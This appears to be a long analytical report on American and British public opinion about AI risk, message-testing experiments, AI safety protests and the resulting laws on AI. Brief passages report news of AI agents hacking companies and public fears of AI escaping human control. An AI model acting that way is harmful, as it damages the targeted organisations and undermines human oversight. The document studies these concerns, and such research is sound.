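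Seven cases are very few for separating causes. Suppose someone checks 20 irrelevant features, each with an even chance of turning up in any campaign. The chance that a given one appears in all five successes and neither failure is 1 in 128, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{127}{128}\right)^{20} \approx 15\%$$

A campaign's features are even more likely to seem to fit its outcome if they are judged after the outcome is known, because a demand tends to look narrow once it has been met.

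The selection is also skewed, because people remember and write about successful campaigns. Most campaigns fail, but five of these seven succeeded. Failed campaigns with a narrow demand and a named harm would show how much these features help, but most of them are forgotten. The cases also span more than half a century and include treaties, statutes and a lawsuit. They come from countries where a majority government can pass almost anything and from one where 41 senators can block most bills.

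Several campaigns succeeded more because of insiders than crowds. Officials, scientists and a lawsuit were mostly responsible for the success on ozone, and judges for the success of Urgenda. The test ban needed both mass concern and two leaders frightened by the Cuban missile crisis. Axworthy's invitation let the mine campaign bypass the countries that could veto a ban. But insiders were not enough on their own. The cap-and-trade campaign had plenty of them and lost, and Miliband gave way only after thousands of postcards had made the bill politically safe for Cameron to support. The freeze campaign had the largest crowd of the seven but hardly any allies in power who could deliver what it wanted.

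Friends of the Earth's attempt to repeat its success abroad is a better test than comparing such different campaigns. From 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries lobbied for climate laws like Britain's, and the British Foreign Office paid for some of the seminars promoting the idea. Carter and Childs report that the financial crisis pushed climate down the agenda, and that lobbying individual members of parliament worked less well where voters choose between party lists. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups and a parliamentary committee supported a draft bill. The fossil fuel industry opposed it, and the governing Socialists withdrew it just before the April 2010 election.

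## How worried is the public about AI, and how high does it rank?

Most Americans say AI worries them, but far fewer count it among the issues that matter most to their vote, and hardly anyone names it when pollsters ask an open question about the country's problems. People who want binding rules on AI in the United States have to compete for attention with prices and a war with Iran, which worried voters throughout 2026. European climate campaigners faced similar competition when the financial crisis began, and they lost much of the public's attention.

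### What Americans say when pollsters ask about AI

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

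Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults taken the same week, shortly after warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most (86%) wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about pace, 47% wanted the companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

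Quinnipiac's 73% depends a good deal on the words "could potentially". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted in the six days to 5 October, a smaller share of registered voters, 62%, feared that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. On 9–13 October, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* how high various risks from AI were. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

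The same public can give all these answers, because a person can worry about a disaster she thinks is unlikely. The 33% is also close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, so perhaps a third of Americans feel this fear strongly.

Other risks from AI worry more people than extinction does. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater economic inequality, while extinction ranked last. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many people therefore fear existential risk from AI, but it is seldom their main concern about the technology, although campaigners often put it first.

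### How high AI ranks

In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 85% put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). A year earlier, 35% of registered voters chose global warming, though the wording and the sample were different.

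Far fewer than a third of adults mention AI on Gallup's open question, where respondents have to think of the issue themselves. The nearest category in Gallup's results, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1% in April 2026 and less than 0.5% in each of the other six months from January to July.

That category could miss some worry about AI, since someone who expects software to take their job may answer "jobs". But no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment in any of those months. Even if all those answers had been about AI, the combined total would have stayed below 4%.

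In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large companies and 60% for illegal immigration. Yet in July, 12% of Gallup's respondents had named immigration as the country's most important problem. People are evidently used to thinking of immigration as a national problem, but they are not yet used to thinking of AI that way.

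Some polls make it hard for AI to rank at all. Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults on 21–24 August about the most important problem facing the country, and AI was not among the 14 named categories in the results. The economy came first with 22%, the environment and climate got 2%, and any answer about AI must have been counted in the 7% marked "other".

Officials probably noticed that AI ranked low with the public. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to choose the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93%, and AI or data centres by 6%, with almost no difference between the parties. Under the thermostat model, that gave Congress little reason to hurry.

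When Reuters published its October poll, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, called AI an important consideration but said it was not the top issue for most Americans and should not be.

### Is AI becoming more salient?

Concern has grown since 2025. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that, in Quinnipiac's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. In September it was 53%, so the rise may have stopped. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern in an Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September.

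The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Half said they were worried. Anger may matter more than worry for campaigners, because in one of the experiments described below, anger was associated with action when other emotions were not.

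Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of adults agreed in August 2025 that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. The 62% from October 2026 does not establish a fall, because the later question was about the future of humanity and went to registered voters. On a question the pollster did repeat, opposition to the US government using AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026.

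The evidence that salience has risen is much weaker. Gallup's open question shows no trend from January to July. Those readings predate the September warnings about AI agents and President Trump's White House meeting with AI executives on 29 September, so they can't show whether the autumn's news had an effect. AP-NORC's 35% is a single reading. Gallup's October list of voting issues included the construction of data centres, which 30% of registered voters called extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. That is a fairly high share for a subject few voters had heard of three years earlier, but it reflects views on buildings, water and electricity bills as much as on AI. On this evidence, concern about AI rose quickly in 2025 and early 2026, and its salience probably rose a little from almost nothing.

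### How the parties differ

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, though the two lean the same way on most questions. The table combines the polls already mentioned with a June Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,531 adults, reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

| Question (poll and month in 2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
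|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (Economist/YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly (Reuters/Ipsos, October, voters) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
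| Worried about AI taking a job in one's household (Reuters/Ipsos, June) | 61% | 47% | 14 |

The YouGov question is the closest match to Gallup's on climate worry because both measure strong feeling. The 24-point gap between the parties on the YouGov question is closer to their 14-point gap on climate in 2000 than to their 49-point gap in 2017.

Part of the partisan gap on AI may have little to do with AI. Saad reports that in October 2026 Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most of the issues on Gallup's list, as one would expect from the party out of power. Similar shares of each party told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be high priorities. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, issues that divided the parties before they were applied to AI.

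Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In the October poll for ABC and the *Post*, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, the highest figure for any of the 13 issues it covered; corruption in government came next at 41%. A politician could see this as an opportunity, but a voter who cares about AI has no obvious way to vote on it, unlike the young Germans' parents, who could turn to the Greens in 2019.

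### Britain and other countries

People outside the United States also worry about AI without ranking it high among problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public about the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, mental health, unemployment and climate change, which itself does badly in such rankings. Yet 60% worried that AI would disrupt human relationships, 57% worried about jobs, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

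*AI: the growing UK pushback*, which RAi UK (2026) published with King's College London, found that people were becoming more cautious about AI. In its Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults on 12–15 June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used, mostly because of privacy and security (King's College London, 2026). *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reported another British survey that year, of 2,000 people, in which 30% of men and 18% of women thought AI was positive for humanity.

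Using less AI is closer to urgency than telling a survey you are worried, because it is something people do. But it is a private remedy, and someone who has stopped using a chatbot may feel less need to write to her MP. It also does nothing about risks that don't depend on her own use of AI.

*UK Compass*, which combines focus groups with a survey of 2,774 UK adults, is more encouraging for campaigners. It found strong support for more active regulation and concluded that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote. No British general election has yet tested this. Voters are also not especially good at explaining their own votes, and an interview about AI is bound to make AI seem a more important reason for their vote than it is.

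### Which messages make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on 20–21 October 2025 to find out what would turn worry about AI into action. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

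Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score message $m$ is

$$s_m = \frac{B_m - W_m}{N_m}$$

where $B_m$ is how often people chose it as most compelling, $W_m$ how often they chose it as least compelling, and $N_m$ how often it appeared. With 1,063 people answering 15 questions about four messages each, every message appeared about 3,500 times. A score of zero means that people picked it as best and worst equally often. Like a forced choice between voting issues, the method makes people give something up.

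Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The messages on children were the most consistent. Mental health would have averaged zero without one low-scoring sentence about a chatbot therapist. Each theme was tested with only three sentences, so differences in the middle of the ranking mean little.

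In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest, ran a larger trial in Britain. It preregistered its plan of analysis, then had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and used an index to measure their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. People were more willing to act on harm that is happening now and on harm to others they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this is a correlation, and people already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry.

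By the end of the British trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures are better evidence of action than a score, but the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm persuaded the signers.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants knew little about AI and automation, expected them to be bad for jobs and wanted the government to step in. Many also seemed ready to act, judging partly by their signatures on Change.org petitions. Some participants then read competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI. The narratives shifted their policy preferences in the intended direction, but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support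 for the more extreme petitions.

Campaigners for AI rules would normally expect people who become more convinced of a policy to do more for it. Battiston and colleagues think their result helps explain why politicians hesitate to raise the issue. A party that campaigned on AI might persuade people but lose volunteers.

Warnings of AI catastrophe did not reduce people's worry about present harms in University of Zurich research by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In 2025, they tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about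 catastrophe, but all the groups remained more worried about the present harms.

### Where the experiments conflict

Extinction came last in both message tests, one in America and one in Britain, though they had different organisers and methods. That agreement is the strongest result here. Extinction also came last among the risks in the ABC poll.

The two tests differ on jobs, which led in the American test but scored little more than half as much as the environment in the British one. This is partly because Trippenbach and colleagues, who ran the American test, included no messages about the environment, the top theme in Britain. British participants also read about each harm at some length, whereas the Americans compared single sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues also suspect that inflation and living costs made American respondents especially receptive to messages about jobs.

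Their own focus groups give another reason for caution about jobs. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about jobs can be compelling without suggesting anything for the government to do.

The Battiston experiment is harder to reconcile with the advice to campaign on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to raise the political salience of AI, but Battiston and colleagues found that political narratives about AI's economic effects made people less active. Both could be right if people respond to the threat to their jobs but are put off when it is presented as a dispute between parties. A campaign can keep party names out of its leaflets, but it can't stop politicians from making the issue partisan.

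Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive enough to dismiss the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against this, because catastrophic headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe. The simpler reading is that warnings of extinction raise concern but do little for action, though Hoes and Gilardi measured only concern.

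The researchers' affiliations are less of a problem for these studies than one might fear. Two of the four people who ran the American test work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All have an interest in showing that the public can be mobilized. But they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the low score for extinction went against their own experience. Social Change Lab has argued publicly for a larger AI safety movement, and its finding is also inconvenient for groups that campaign on extinction. The Battiston and Hoes teams are academics with no campaign to promote.

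### Why willingness to act is a weak guide to action

It takes no effort to say that a message would make you contact your representative. In a 2006 review of 47 experiments, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran found that treatments which shifted people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations shifted their behaviour by only 0.36. Most of those experiments concerned things a person can do alone, such as exercising. Political action also depends on somebody organising it, so the gap there is probably wider. Three times as many American voters say they would contact officials about global warming as have done so in the past year.

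MaxDiff scores are also relative, so they don't show a message's absolute effect. Suppose one message would get six people in a hundred to sign a petition and another would get five. If everybody agrees on which is better, the weaker message gets the same bottom score it would get if it persuaded nobody. Social Change Lab's index has the same problem if it sets the most effective harm at 100, since a score of 14 would then compare extinction with environmental harm without measuring how many people either would persuade.

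Real petitions are an improvement, but signing one during a survey is still very easy. Participants are already at a screen and being paid for their attention, and they see the petition just after reading about the harm. Britain has about 55 million adults, so if a quarter of them would sign, a petition for AI regulation should collect nearly 14 million names. The largest petition ever on the UK Parliament's website, the 2019 demand to cancel Brexit, collected 6.1 million.

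Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure if, as Oliver and Marwell argued, a campaign depends on a small committed minority, since that minority may respond to different messages from everyone else. Suppose a message about jobs gets 30% of people to sign a petition but none to do more, while a message about extinction gets 5% to sign and one person in a thousand to volunteer at weekends. The jobs message would do better in tests of average response, but the extinction message would recruit the volunteers needed to build an organisation.

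Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede this. They note that members of the AI safety community are unusual because they can hear about mortal danger and still act, and they recommend looking for the kinds of people most likely to join in. They sorted respondents to their five-country survey into 20 groups and picked out five that reported greater readiness for civic action and were either more concerned about AI or in jobs more exposed to it. Their message test, with 1,063 respondents, was too small to identify the most committed people. If one person in a thousand would give up weekends for the cause, the sample would include only about one.

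## What has campaigning on AI won so far?

A survey of a thousand people is too small to find the few who will give up a weekend to campaign for AI rules, but reporters can count them at rallies. PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems until companies can make them safe. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people, including the organiser, came to its British branch's first protest in 2023. By November 2026 PauseAI could gather about 1,000. In the same three years several governments passed binding laws on AI. None of these laws does what PauseAI most wants, which is to stop companies from building more powerful systems, and most of them owe more to officials, insiders or a widely reported death than to marches.

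### From open letters to street protests

The campaign began with an open letter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy for them because it called for no specific action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe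 and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed that statement.

Several groups have tried to turn signatures into pressure. PauseAI organises protests and forbids its members to do anything illegal. Stop AI, a smaller Californian group, blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of its members. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators one at a time, and by the end of 2025 more than 100 British MPs and peers had backed its call for binding rules. In September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians pressed Labour's Andy Burnham to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Ministers can ignore such a request, as they ignored the campaign for a climate bill until 412 MPs had signed its petition and the opposition had joined in.

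PauseAI has also taken up lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a favourable account by an attendee of the group's conference, describes lobbying training and local organisers who kept going back to their representatives. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports a meeting at which Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the code of practice under the EU's AI law could be extended to systems that companies use only internally. This is only a suggestion so far, but it would be a useful change because a dangerous system can do harm without being on sale.

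### How many people march

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. In March nearly 200 people in San Francisco marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in the newsletter Transformer, put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The marchers wanted each company to promise to stop development if all the others did. The demand addressed free riding among laboratories, each of which fears losing ground by stopping alone.

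The campaign's best month for recruitment was September. There were reports of AI agents hacking companies, and Jacob Coxon quit his job as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Newspapers also quoted an Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10% (IBTimes UK, *10% Chance of Extinction*, 2026). Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. Joseph Miller, its director, said the message had suddenly clicked after three years.

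Many of the new recruits did not join street protests. Campaigners protested outside Downing Street on 15 September, and two days later about two dozen people joined a "Stop the AI Race" rally at a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). According to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), PauseAI's rally on 21 November drew around 1,000 people, and the group described it as its largest yet. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about one recruit in 20 attended that rally, even if everyone there was a recruit.

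On 5 December hundreds of people marched from the BBC's headquarters in London to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull The Plug, a newer group that campaigns against the harms AI is already doing. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, also reported hundreds of marchers, writing for *Socialist Worker*, a newspaper that supports such protests and had no reason to play down the turnout. On the same day, several hundred people joined a PauseAI demonstration in Stockholm, according to the news service Omni, as cited in Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

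These crowds are small next to the million or so who marched for a nuclear freeze in 1982, or the 170,000 New Zealanders who joined a climate strike in 2019. But the campaign is three years old, and it has started to draw on existing organisations. On 20 October activists in 50 American cities and campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development and action by Congress. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office, so the number of sites is a poor guide to turnout. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched the organiser, Irreplaceable, in August. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners that include the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. Movements usually grow out of existing groups, as McAdam's Montgomery example showed, and AI campaigners had few of these before 2026.

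### What the law now requires

| Result | Binding? | Position in December 2026 | What mainly produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, on the largest AI models | No | Vetoed in 2024 | Campaign groups promoted it, and AI companies helped to stop it |
| California's SB 53, on safety disclosure | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Insiders, after the fight over SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act, on safety disclosure | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 | Legislators and campaign groups, with industry weakening it |
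| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Apply since August 2025 | Officials and the arrival of ChatGPT |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Officials, with industry winning the delay |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Teenagers' deaths and their parents' campaigning |
| US Take It Down Act, on intimate images | Yes | In force | Victims and sponsors from both parties |
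| Federal ban on state AI laws | No | Removed by the Senate in 2025 | Populist Republicans and state officials |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, for countries that ratify it | Open for signature since 2024 | Diplomats |
| Declarations at AI summits | No | No duties | Governments, with scientists advising |
| Local bans on new data centres | Yes, but mostly temporary | In force in scattered towns and counties | Residents |

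### California and New York

SB 1047 was the campaigners' most ambitious bill. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode, which young people founded. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it regulated models by size and ignored how risky their uses were.

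Newsom also appointed a group of academics to propose something better. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based his next bill on their report, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom signed it as SB 53 in September 2025. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

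SB 53 is binding by the tests Abbott and colleagues proposed, since it is a statute, it specifies what companies must do, and the attorney general can enforce it. But it is not strict, because a company that publishes a plan, follows it and reports its accidents can train any model it likes. It resembles a cap set above current emissions, except that later legislators may be able to use the disclosures. Insiders wrote the law, but Newsom probably would not have wanted their report if the campaign for SB 1047 had not put a bill on his desk.

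The effect of industry pressure is clearer in New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The changes removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine to $3 million, and brought much of the text in line with California's law. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California requires, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

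### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and two years before the pause letter, so AI campaigners can't claim to have started it. The original draft regulated particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT's success persuaded legislators to add rules for general-purpose models. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with the act's requirements on transparency and on testing models by attacking them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover from August 2026.

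The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from the same month. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in November the Commission proposed a delay. The Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of these rules to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028. No comparable group of citizens was defending the rules. Stokes found the same pattern in American energy law, where utilities worked to weaken a law after the public had stopped paying attention.

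### Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's musicians and children, had negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it. Republican governors and state attorneys general also objected to the provision, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, campaigned against it on his show. The writer Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement on AI safety, gives most of the credit to this populist pressure and very little to PauseAI.

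The vote imposed no duties on AI companies, but without it SB 53 and the RAISE Act might never have taken effect. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws tried again with the defence bill that autumn and failed. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a federal law that would override state AI laws.

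Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Only two members of the House voted against it. Teenage victims had campaigned for it, and no large company wanted to defend such images. Bills on advanced AI have made much less progress. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing of the most advanced systems. The people who walked out in October 2026 were still asking Congress for a law.

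President Biden's 2023 executive order went further than anything Congress has done on advanced AI. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and it was mostly the work of insiders. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, about fifteen months after it was signed, and few voters are likely to have noticed.

### Chatbots and children

Specific events led to the rules on chatbots for minors. A 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for a law. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, remind children that they are talking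 to software, and keep sexual material away from them. Families can sue for violations.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it. The two decisions suggest that naming a specific harm can make some law almost unavoidable within weeks, but that the industry can still have a good deal of influence over which law passes.

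### International texts

PauseAI wants a treaty, but governments have mostly produced declarations. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reports that PauseAI was planning a protest there and ControlAI was running advertisements in London. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also ended without binding commitments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign even the Paris statement.

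The only AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not loss of control. It lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It therefore resembles the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer more than the Montreal Protocol. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but governments have not done so.

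### Data centres

Gallup reported in May 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it, while 27% were in favour. Quinnipiac found 72% against one in their community. People object to most large buildings near their homes, so some of this opposition has nothing to do with AI, but fewer people (53%) told Gallup they would oppose a nuclear power plant nearby. Opponents mostly cited local effects, such as those on water and electricity.

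Worry about AI in general is diffuse, and a person who fears for her job or her children has no obvious official to complain to. But when a company applies to build a data centre on a field outside her town, there is a map, a hearing date and a council whose members need her vote. Her neighbours have the same reason to attend and will notice if she doesn't, so Olson's problem of organising a latent group largely disappears. The council also gives up less by refusing than a national government would, because it loses only some tax revenue and a few permanent jobs.

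Residents have won many of their fights against new data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after an outcry over a secretive project. The same month the council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for one, and in December the council in nearby Chandler rejected another by 7 votes to 0. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

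A moratorium is legally binding, but most last a year or so and cover one town. In Tucson, the developer went ahead with its plans on land outside the city. If companies build elsewhere, total computing changes little, though delays and higher costs may slow them down a bit. Nobody has shown that people who defeat a data centre go on to campaign about AI. McAdam and Boudet's study of risky energy projects found no lasting movement anywhere, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming they do.

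National politicians have noticed the local opposition to data centres. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity, after a campaign about rising electricity bills in which data centres featured heavily. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Their bill ties a popular local cause to a national issue that hardly any voters name as a priority. It had no realistic chance of passing, but it is the clearest attempt yet to get people who live near data centres to support limits on AI itself.

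### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent money on elections as well as lobbying. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. By spring 2026 it said it had raised $140 million, although it had officially reported a little over $75 million, according to Transformer. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who favoured strict rules for the industry.

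The AI industry's money went to both sides. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. In Brulle's lobbying data, utilities were also split over the 2009 climate bill.

The candidates had mixed results in the spring primaries. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress who wanted to return. Melissa Bean won her Democratic primary and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly kept her nomination with the help of money from the Anthropic-funded side. A few primaries can't show what the money achieved, because committees like to back likely winners and their advertisements were often about immigration or Trump instead of AI. That choice of subjects suggests that people who had studied the voters closely didn't think AI would move them.

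Money can influence legislators even when it doesn't decide an election. Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Any legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill in 2026 could see that they might be targeted too. PauseAI had no comparable reward to offer legislators who sponsored one.

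### Should campaigners build a movement?

In September 2025, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people worried about advanced AI already had broad public support for regulation and officials' respect for their experts. He thought a popular movement would put both at risk.

Part of Leicht's argument is that nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and that the answer changes with the technology. If a movement had formed in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would now be useless. Experts can change their minds quickly, but he thinks crowds can't, because their members see a new demand as a betrayal. He compares this to the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which united people with very different motives behind one aim and could not move them on to another. Road safety campaigners could switch from seatbelts to speed limits because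 road deaths showed whether they were succeeding, but campaigners trying to prevent extinction have no such count to go by.

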